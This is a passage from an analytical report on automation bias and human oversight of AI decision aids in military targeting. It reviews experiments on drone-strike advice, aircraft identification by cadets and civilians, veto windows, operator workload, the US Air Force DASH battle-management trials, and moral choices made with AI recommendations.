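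The robot's appearance mattered little. Students responded the same way to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% with a box-like machine that had the same speech, and 65.1% with the same box using only a text display. A human shape therefore seems to make no difference, though responsive speech may raise the rate by three or four percentage points.

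The robot's agreement raised people's confidence in their first answer by about 16 points, although it carried no information. An assessor could easily miss this effect. An operator who reports being more confident after the software agreed may have learned nothing from it.

### Putting the experiments on one scale

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. Then they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 seconds for each of the first five and 7 seconds for each of the rest. After most answers, they received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from a human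 analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The rates at which people changed their answers in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies counted different trials. In the large survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents changed their answer in 23% of all trials with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed and there was no reason to change. Holbrook and colleagues' drone-strike rates of 58% and 67% count only trials in which the robot disagreed. Including the trials in which it agreed lowers these rates to 30% and 35%.

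| Participants and task | Right answers without advice | Changed their answer, as a share of all trials with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students, drone strikes | 72% | 30% |
| Online adults, drone strikes | 65% | 35% |
| Adults in nine countries, aircraft | 53% in practice | 23% |
| Young civilians from the same survey, aircraft | 52% in practice | 23% |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 77% in practice | 14% |

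The civilians' average practice score was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and the feedback showed them this. They therefore had no strong reason to prefer their own answers to the machine's. Some of what looks like automation bias among them may be a sensible response to their own poor performance.

A difference in denominators also explains why Kahn and colleagues give two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong advice. The unadjusted figures are 9.0% of trials for civilians and 3.9% for cadets, while the adjusted estimates are 18.2% and 8.3%. The lower figures are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice (143 of 1,592 for civilians and 20 of 516 for cadets). The advice was right in about half of those trials, and dividing by only the other half gives about 18% and 8%. The adjusted estimates use only trials with wrong advice and allow for differences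 in age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI. They better measure how often wrong advice changes someone's mind. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians and from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets. The equivalent figure for the students in the drone-strike experiment is about 38%.

Even these rates probably understate how many of the machine's errors would go uncorrected, because Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if they switch to it. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft, heard the software make the same mistake and kept the answer would not count, even though the final answer was wrong.

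### Whether the cadets rejected good advice

The same definition causes a bigger problem with algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not reduced their aversion.

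The cadets' 229 "rejections" can't all have been refusals to correct a mistake. They make up 44.4% of all 516 trials, but about 89% of the 258 or so in which the advice was right. If they were all such refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least 89% of the time, but they were right 77% of the time. The count almost certainly includes trials in which a cadet identified the aircraft correctly, the software agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

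Relative AI reliance would be a better guide to aversion, because it leaves out first answers that were already right. The paper does not report it, but it can be roughly estimated. If the cadets were as accurate in the test as in practice, their first answers were wrong in about 59 of the 258 trials where the advice was right, and they accepted the correction in about 29 of those. That would still be a real reluctance to take good advice, but much less than the 89% figure suggests. An assessor given a figure for "rejected recommendations" should ask whether it includes recommendations the operator already agreed with.

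None of these figures covers omission errors, which Kahn and colleagues also count as automation bias, following a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. In the aircraft task, people who received no advice could not revise their answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss something the software had missed.

### What the West Point comparison shows about training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, while acknowledging that they cannot prove it. The cadets did let through less wrong advice, but they differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training:

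- The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after generative AI had become widely available.
- Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. In the nine-country survey, women changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men.
- The cadets scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own eyes.
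- The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.
- The cadets volunteered through a course whose director offered a small amount of credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

The gap remains after adjusting for sex and practice accuracy, so those two differences probably don't explain all of it. But the statistical model can't adjust for the year or for how hard people tried. AI background also had no detectable effect on following wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference. Military selection, motivation or general practice at recognising equipment could explain the results equally well. To find out what a course does, an academy would have to assign cadets at random to take it earlier or later, and test both groups after the first has taken it but before the second has.

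### Labels that cadets could ignore

The Australian shoot/no-shoot experiments compared accuracy with different labels instead of counting changes of mind, because the cadets, 54 in the first round and 27 in the second, saw any label together with the scene. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no significant effect of the labels in either round. They had blurred and darkened the clips for the second round because they suspected the first set had been too clear for labels to matter.

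With clear clips, cadets made the right decision in 78.6% of cases with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred clips, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%. (The paper attributes these numbers to one of its two series of clips, but they average to its overall accuracy for both.) If each decision is treated as independent, the results for clear clips are compatible with a wrong label lowering accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with a correct one, or raising it by 5. So neither the first round nor the smaller second one rules out a label that misleads people in one case out of ten, which would be a serious fault in a weapon sight.

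One estimate came close to statistical significance. For the blurred clips of a person in uniform with a rifle, the statistical model gives a 90% chance of a correct decision with a correct label, 87% with a wrong one and 70% with none. If that difference is real, even a wrong label may have helped, perhaps by drawing attention to what the person was carrying. Testing this would require more cadets.

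The model also gives further evidence against the claim that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. Many of the errors involved an oddly shaped camera. When a person in uniform held it and the label was wrong, the model estimates that cadets shot the person in 68% of cases in clear clips and 80% in blurred ones. Its coefficients imply that a correct label would have reduced this to about 65% in clear clips and not at all in blurred ones. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the labels failed to help where cadets most needed them. Most cadets also said afterwards that they had made the right decision, even when they had not.

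In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect. The cadets may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. People may also prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because the robot in Holbrook's drone-strike experiments also said it could be wrong, and people still followed its advice. But unlike Holbrook's participants, the cadets could look at the object while they decided and could spot the software's obvious mistakes.

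### Uncertainty about one's own perception

Of the factors that may lead people to follow a machine's advice, doubt about their own perception has the most consistent support. In the drone-strike experiment, students who reversed an answer had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Among the Australian cadets, 34% said that a wrong label had affected them negatively in the clear clips, and 45% said so for the blurred ones.

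Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the machine does better than people in the cases they find hard. This may not be true of imagery, because fog, smoke or camouflage can degrade the picture for the operator and the software at once. The operator then defers most when the advice is worst. An assessor should measure the software's accuracy on the images that operators find difficult, since an average over all images could hide the problem.

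Operators' confidence also has to follow their accuracy for this to work. The camera example shows how this can fail, because the cadets were sure of what they saw and had no reason to consult the label. A test should have operators rate their confidence before they see the advice. If they are as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, they will ignore the software when they need it, even if they are reminded to "use it when in doubt".

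### What operators hear about the system

In the aircraft experiments, the researchers told some people that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in training. In the nine-country survey, the stronger description raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points, and it had a clear effect only on people who already trusted AI more than average. A human analyst described as well tested was the most persuasive adviser. When the adviser was described as still in training, people preferred the algorithm to the human analyst.

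The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as tested as for one described as untested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young civilians made almost no distinction. (These rates come from a separate comparison, whose overall rates are about half the 14% and 23% in the paper's summary tables. The paper does not explain why, so the ratio is more useful than the levels.) Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of justified confidence, but both kinds of adviser were right half the time. The experiment shows that cadets respect a claim about testing. If a supplier exaggerated its tests, people with that attitude would be easier to mislead than the civilians.

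More specific information may be safer. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which some participants were told how often mine-recognition software gave false alarms. Those who weren't told became readier to report mines themselves when they used a version that raised many false alarms, although mines were no more common. Those who knew the rate kept about the same threshold for reporting mines whichever version they used. So an assessor should ask operators what kind of mistake the system makes most often, rather than whether they think it is reliable. If members of a unit can't answer, they have probably learned about the system from its reputation.

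People's experience with a machine can matter as much as what they are told about it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This helps to explain the contrast between the robot and the Australian labels. The cadets lost trust in the labels once they saw a mistake, whereas the robot's partners never saw it proved wrong, so to them it resembled a reliable system. Many targeting staff are in a similar position to the robot's partners, because they seldom find out whether an identification was correct.

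### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They thought people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, beginners would overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it, and more experienced people would know its limits. They combined answers about knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

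The evidence is weaker for the curve's fall than for its rise. Half the respondents scored below 0.2, only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and nobody scored above 0.9. The published coefficients give 16% only at an index of 1. At 0.9 they give about 19%, hardly different from the figure at the bottom of the scale. The peak's position is also uncertain. The raw averages peak near the typical respondent's score, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, a higher score than more than three-quarters of the sample had.

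The curve also does not measure automation bias directly, because it counts every change of answer, good or bad. Beginners might have accepted more wrong advice, more right advice or both. Horowitz and Kahn do separate good changes from bad ones for people who had done badly during practice. In that group, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps, although the share also depends on how many of their first answers were wrong.

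The West Point results fit the curve poorly. The cadets' average index of 0.41 would put them at the curve's peak, where reliance should be greatest, yet they changed their answers least. Kahn and colleagues calculated the index slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, an assessor has little reason to accept a high score on an AI quiz as evidence that an operator will use the software well.

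### A professional stake in the task

People may also check advice more carefully when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with relevant training did tasks outside their normal work. In the remaining studies, experts did realistic work from their own field, and the bias was much weaker. In all four studies that found no bias, experts also did work from their own field.

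That pattern would help explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians. But it rests on 13 studies, and many of those that found bias also used harder tasks, such as predicting the future from incomplete data. The experts also had both more skill and more at stake, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

Medical research offers strong evidence that professionals can follow a machine's wrong advice even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced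 ones. Experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it, even though the radiologists could study the images themselves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians also showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

The radiologists' situation resembled an intelligence analyst's more closely than those in the military experiments did. They were reading ambiguous images and saw a suggestion from the start, made by a system that had just been right ten times in a row. An assessor who wants to know how a unit would cope should recreate those conditions with the unit's own analysts and imagery.

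Being responsible for the result may reduce automation bias more than expertise does. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in personnel selection, reports that earlier flight-simulator research found less of it among people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Another flight-simulator study found crews as prone to it as individuals. If the same holds for targeting, a second officer who reviews the same recommendation on the same screen adds less protection than one would expect from the extra signature.

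## Setting the division of work, the time allowed and the workload

An officer with ten seconds to review a recommendation can do little to assess it, however skilled or conscientious. Designers and commanders largely determine how much operators can use their judgment when they decide which stages of the work to automate, whether the system waits for approval, and how many systems or recommendations each person handles. An assessor can learn much about these decisions from manuals, rosters and logs before testing any operators.

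### Automating information or the choice of action

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared aids at different stages of automation in a simulated targeting task. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. An information aid listed the possible pairings and left the choice to the participant, while three kinds of decision aid ranked or recommended pairings. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

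People decided faster when the automation was correct. But when an aid that was 80% reliable failed, accuracy fell more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid, probably because people given a list of pairings still had to compare them, while a recommendation let them skip the comparison. At 60% reliability, failures of either kind of aid reduced accuracy, so information aids are safer only if the information is reasonably good.

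Prével and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that decision aids help, because people chose more accurately with a correct recommendation than with basic information alone. Whether a decision aid is better overall than an information aid depends on how often the decision aid fails. If it raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong, compared with an information aid, it must be right more than 80% of the time to do better overall. It needs to be more reliable still if its failures lead to wrongful strikes.

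Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found a similar trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, then calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between rank and people's performance. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but also with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The trade-off was strongest in experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for choosing an action, where the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

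The last figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments behind it seem to have tested a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The figure also applies directly to a targeting cell that loses its software to jamming or a cyberattack, but only indirectly to one whose software gives wrong advice, such as misidentifying a tractor. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The results are still a good reason to test a unit both with the software's recommendations switched off and with wrong ones inserted, since a crew may cope with one and not the other.

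### Approval or veto

Whether a system waits for approval matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose a system that is 95% accurate recommends 60 strikes in an hour, and its operator has time to examine only 40. Of the other 20, about 19 will be right and one wrong. If the system needs approval, none of the 20 goes ahead, so the force misses about 19 legitimate strikes and avoids one wrongful one. If the system acts unless someone stops it, all 20 go ahead even though no one has examined them.

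The best argument for a veto is that a warship under missile attack could be lost if it misses 19 chances to fire. The argument is much weaker for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. But requiring approval offers little protection if commanders blame the operator for unread recommendations, because the operator can then keep up only by approving all 60.

Keeping the final decision may also help people stay attentive. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a setup in which the computer found and identified targets but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they controlled the release.

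Operators can redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. In an experiment published by Cummings and Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawks while handling other tasks. Those supervising 16 had significantly lower situation awareness and did significantly worse on three performance measures. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

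That experiment varied the number of missiles but not the approval rule, so it can't show whether a veto is worse. Cummings and Mitchell addressed vetoes in 2008 with a model of one person supervising several drones. Giving the operator only a veto should remove most routine interaction and so let one person supervise more drones. But the operator still had to notice when a drone needed attention, and delays from lost situation awareness reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36% compared with a model that ignored waiting.

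Operators whose only role is to veto lose situation awareness because they have no need to follow events until something looks wrong, and they then have to catch up before the time to veto runs out. In an invented example, an officer busy with another target might take 3 seconds to notice an alert, 10 to find the place on the map, 20 to work out what has changed, 20 to examine the vehicle and 5 to decide and press the button. That makes 58 seconds, so a 30-second veto window would close before the officer could decide. An assessor can measure real times by triggering an alert while the crew is occupied with something else, since a crew already watching for the alert would respond much faster than usual.

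### How many systems one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator must then spend on it:

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a drone can search for 8 minutes alone and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve four others while it searches, so the fan-out is five. This assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the exact moment it needs help. In practice, a drone waits while the operator finishes with another one, notices the request and remembers what this drone was doing. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time (WT):

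fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Two minutes of waiting reduces the fan-out in the example from five to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting times lowered the estimates by up to 67%. Waiting also grows as drones are added, so a figure measured with two drones can't simply be used for six.

Each of these drones takes up 20% of the operator's time, so even without waiting, a person who supervises five is busy every minute. The 70% limit from the Tomahawk experiment would allow only three.

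For weapons, the neglect time has to reflect how long a judgment stays valid, which may be much shorter than the time the machine can fly alone. A loitering munition may need no piloting for an hour, but if people could walk into the target area within 4 minutes of the last check, the neglect time is 4 minutes. With the same 2 minutes each for interaction and waiting, the fan-out is two. A supplier who quotes a fan-out of 20 has probably based it on how long the munition can fly without piloting.

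The combination of tasks matters as well as the number of machines. Prével and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people supervised 4, 8 or 12 search-and-rescue robots. Those who only directed the exploration, or only looked for victims on a screen, achieved more as robots were added. Those who did both performed worse with 12 robots than with 8, and people found the work more demanding with each increase. A demonstration in which the operator only steers is therefore weak evidence of how an operator who must also identify targets would perform.

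### How long a real check takes

If a system produces 60 recommendations an hour and three reviewers share them equally, each reviewer gets 20, with 3 minutes per recommendation. If two reviewers must sign each one, the time falls to 90 seconds. If only one must sign but reviewers keep 30% of their time free for radio calls and questions, they have about 2 minutes per recommendation.

A thorough check could take twice as long as those 3 minutes. The times below are illustrative, and optimistic for a target in a town.

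| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Find the location and read what led to the recommendation | 0.5 |
| Identify the target in the raw imagery | 1 |
| Compare the identification with a source the software did not use | 1.5 |
| Look for civilians nearby and check the no-strike list | 1 |
| Examine the assumptions behind the estimate of civilian harm | 1 |
| Weigh the harm against the military advantage, consider alternatives and decide | 1 |
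| **Total** | **6** |

If each check takes 6 minutes, 60 recommendations an hour require six reviewers working without pause, or nine who are busy 70% of the time. Three reviewers who are busy 70% of the time could check 21 an hour. If they get through 60, they must be skipping part of the check, probably a step the log doesn't record, such as the comparison with another source. More sophisticated software may lengthen the check because, as the ICRC points out, greater complexity brings more points of failure.

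A short final review can be more than a formality if people have already examined the evidence. Analysts may have watched the building for a week, or 20 of the recommendations may concern vehicles in one convoy that a reviewer has already identified. An assessor should add up the time everyone spent examining the evidence and leave out time spent copying the software's conclusion into another form.

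An average can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each of 18 recommendations and 28 minutes on each of the other two averages almost 3 minutes, so the assessor needs the individual times. Difficult cases should take longer than easy ones. If a clear image of a tank in the desert and a blurred one in a village both take 15 seconds, the reviewer is probably not examining either. Recommendations also come in bursts. If 20 of the hour's 60 arrive within 10 minutes and can't wait, three reviewers sharing them have 90 seconds for each.

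Pressure on the time available for human judgment is growing. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, treats both compressed decision times and automation as sources of friction in targeting. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations as operations speed up. Doing this takes time as well as knowledge. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) accepts that training can speed up habitual responses, such as a pilot's reaction to a threat, but argues that it can't speed up reflective deliberation. If so, training reviewers can't make up for giving them only 20 seconds to review a recommendation.

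Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Commanders and experts would do some of their deliberation beforehand, deciding what an autonomous system may do. To prepare, they would study fast systems slowed down in simulation and slow systems sped up. This approach suits a ship's defence against missiles, where the possible situations are few and predictable. It suits strikes in towns much less, because the people writing the directive could not know who would be in the street at the time.

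### Boredom, fatigue and stress

Giving operators less to do helps only up to a point. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described comes from experiments in the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face and report its occasional double jumps, a task meant to resemble radar watch. An operator with a veto over a reliable system has a similar job, with even rarer signals. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, lists monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stable periods with few critical decisions among the causes of complacency. It suggests that operators regularly practise critical events and be given tasks that keep them alert.

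Devitt describes another remedy, in which the system condenses uneventful periods and alerts the operator when it detects a change or something ambiguous. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, works in roughly this way and hands over to a remote operator for tasks such as avoiding collisions. People don't have to watch hours of empty sea, but they see only what the software selects, which exposes them to omission errors. Someone should regularly check a random sample of the periods the software left out.

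Fatigue makes a decision aid more useful and harder to check, so a tired crew has two reasons to accept its advice. Time pressure also tends to lock people into one way of solving a problem even when a better one exists. Testing a rested crew shows little about its judgment at the end of a night shift weeks into a campaign. Where testing at such times is impractical, logs may help. If crews reject advice less often or review it more quickly towards the end of shifts, while the mix of cases stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause.

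### Speed and errors in the US Air Force's experiments

The most relevant recent evidence on machine-assisted planning comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For each experiment, companies and military programmers had about two weeks to build software for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In April 2025, the software suggested actions such as targeting, rescue or resupply (AFCEA, *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*). In July, it matched weapons to targets (Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025). In September, American, Canadian and British staff tested software that wrote more complete plans (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026).

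| Experiment | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Average decision time fell seven-fold with the software | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes for people | Accuracy on par with people's, though in one case only 70% of recommendations were valid |
| September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

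The July speeds come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which calculates that the software was 400 times as fast as people. That figure covers writing the plans but not checking them. If an officer needed 2 minutes to check each plan, the software's ten plans would take just over 20 minutes, or about 2 minutes each. People took 5.3 minutes to write each of theirs, so the software with checking would be about 2.6 times as fast.

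Checking the plans would not be easy, either. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the experiment, said that some of the software's plans were not viable and that the errors were subtle. For instance, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, software would have to narrow them down, and a person would judge only the few it selected.

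The September result is a more serious challenge to the assumption that people do better, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, under conditions that suited the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of briefing to remember. The best tool's maker had reformatted all the data and rewritten the briefing so that its software could use them. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Staff working on familiar problems with their own data might well do much better than 48%.

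In the April experiment, crews worked first without the software and then with it on similar scenarios, so practice may account for part of the improvement. "On par" is also hard to interpret without the human error rate, because the machine could be seldom wrong or wrong as often as the struggling planners in September.

The published results report the quality of the machines' plans but not how many of the bad ones the crews caught, which is what an assessor of human judgment needs to know. A tool whose plans are viable 97% of the time still produces 30 bad ones in every thousand, and staff who struggle to write a viable plan may not recognise a flawed one. The Air Force could test this by planting a few flawed plans and publishing the crews' commission and rejection rates.

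Later experiments have mostly added evidence about speed. In May 2026, crews in a larger version called MASH used several companies' tools together. *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites a captain who said that the team completed five or six tasks an hour instead of one. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund said early results showed much faster decisions but analysis was continuing. That rate of five or six tasks an hour leaves 10 to 12 minutes per task, which could be enough for a proper check if the crews used the time to do one.

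### When machine support frees attention

Supporters of these tools reply that software gives people more room for judgment by taking over the searching, sorting and calculating. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Frost, who led research on another DASH experiment in 2026, said a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's cognitive resources. This is plausible, since an officer who spends 2 of 6 minutes hunting for files has at most 4 minutes left for judgment.

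Whether the officer's judgment improves depends on how the time saved is used. At 6 minutes a case, an officer handles ten cases an hour. If software finds the files, the officer can spend the 2 minutes saved on each case on the imagery and the civilians nearby. But if the commander raises the quota to 15 cases an hour, each case gets the same 4 minutes of examination as before, and the officer is responsible for 50% more cases.

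People may also spend the freed attention on something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when they used the automation to do other things. A lighter workload does not guarantee better decisions either. In one experiment with army participants, those who took directions from a computer had a lower workload but were less accurate and had poorer situation awareness. Automation does not always lighten the workload. In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, people found the work easier with more automation in six of twelve experiments, no different in four and harder in two.

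The reply is strongest when the software gathers and arranges evidence but leaves people to interpret it, and when commanders keep the number of cases steady. It can also hold for software that drafts plans, if people have the time and skill to rework them. One lieutenant in the September experiment described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on. An assessor can test the claim by comparing the same unit before and after it receives the software. If the software has freed attention for judgment, operators will spend more time per case on the raw evidence and catch more of the errors the assessor planted. If they only process more cases, the unit has used the saved time to increase its output.

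## Testing moral judgment and the sense of responsibility

An operator who has correctly identified a target, with enough time to check it, still has to decide whether the attack is worth the harm it could cause. Testers can mark an identification right or wrong because an aircraft is either hostile or friendly, but they have no correct answer for a decision such as risking ten soldiers to save five. Researchers therefore study whether a machine's advice changes such decisions, and whether the people who make them still feel responsible.

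Civilian volunteers are poor substitutes for soldiers in tests of moral judgment. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment on whether a commander should let people fleeing shelling into a military camp. Civilians were about equally divided, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. The Belgian experiments described below used military participants, as did an American one with robot and human advisers.

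### Risking allies to stop an enemy

Salatino and colleagues built their task at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each of 31 cadets played a drone operator and looked at a grid of 2,500 cells that stood for a radar display. A hundred grey cells each represented ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials a white cell represented an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If the cadet attacked, the enemy would die, but allies within five cells might die too. Their risk of death ranged from 50% in the nearest ring of cells to 10% in the fifth, and 10, 20 or 30 allies could be exposed to it:

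expected loss from attacking = allies exposed × probability of death

With 20 allies at a 20% risk, an attack causes four allied deaths on average, one fewer than holding fire. At a 30% risk, it causes six.

Cadets did 45 trials at each of three levels of help. At the basic level, they could click on the enemy to outline the danger area. At the information level, they also saw the risk on a scale from yellow to red. At the recommendation level, they saw the outline and a "yes" or "no" on whether to attack. The recommendation always favoured the smaller expected loss, but the researchers didn't tell the cadets this.

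| Average over all levels of help | Enemy, allies at risk | Enemy, no allies at risk | No enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 54.2% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Chose the smaller expected loss | 84.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Response time | 4.6 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Binding score | 119 ms | 147 ms | 146 ms |

The level of help had no significant effect on how often cadets attacked, but the attack rate was a poor measure for detecting an effect. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risks, attacking gives the smaller loss in seven, holding fire in seven, and the two are equal in one. Cadets would attack in about half of the risky trials whether they obeyed every recommendation, ignored the advice and did the sums themselves, or tossed a coin.

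The share of choices with the smaller expected loss is more informative. Over all trials, it was 94.1% with basic help, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with a recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was significant. Cadets were almost perfect when no allies were at risk, so most of that three-point difference probably came from the risky trials, where it would amount to nearly ten points. (The test for such a concentration fell just short of significance, at p = .08.)

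Salatino and colleagues conclude that the advice changed the cadets' moral choices, but it may only have helped them compare losses more accurately. A cadet might also hold fire when attacking would cost fewer lives, believing that killing allies is worse than failing to stop an enemy from killing them. Under the scoring, this counts as the inferior choice. A higher score may therefore mean that the advice corrected a miscalculation or that cadets followed it against their convictions. An assessor can tell which happened by asking people to estimate the losses before they choose.

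Help did not speed up the risky decisions, but cadets felt less responsible when they had more of it. On the scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation. Intentional binding, the indirect measure based on perceived time, did not change significantly with the level of help, but it was weaker when allies were at risk, possibly because cadets distanced themselves from the potential harm. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge a programming flaw that may have given the three types of trial different mixes of tone delays. If the program reshuffled the delays for each cadet, the flaw would typically shift the difference between two types of trial by about 10 milliseconds, too little to explain the 28 milliseconds they found.

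### Advice from an aggressive or a conservative AI

The same researchers then varied the AI's leaning in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), where cadets did a similar task with no AI, an aggressive AI and a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. Better calculation by the AI can't easily explain this, because an aggressive AI and a conservative one can't both give the best advice on the same kind of case. Whoever sets the AI's leaning therefore has some influence over decisions that operators may regard as their own.

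Cadets felt less responsible with either AI. If they had wanted the machine mainly as an excuse for harsh decisions, their sense of responsibility might have dropped only with the aggressive AI. Binding was stronger in the morally difficult trials, which is the opposite of the earlier result. Until someone explains the reversal, an assessor shouldn't use binding to argue that hard moral choices strengthen or weaken the sense of agency.

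### Four seconds to decide

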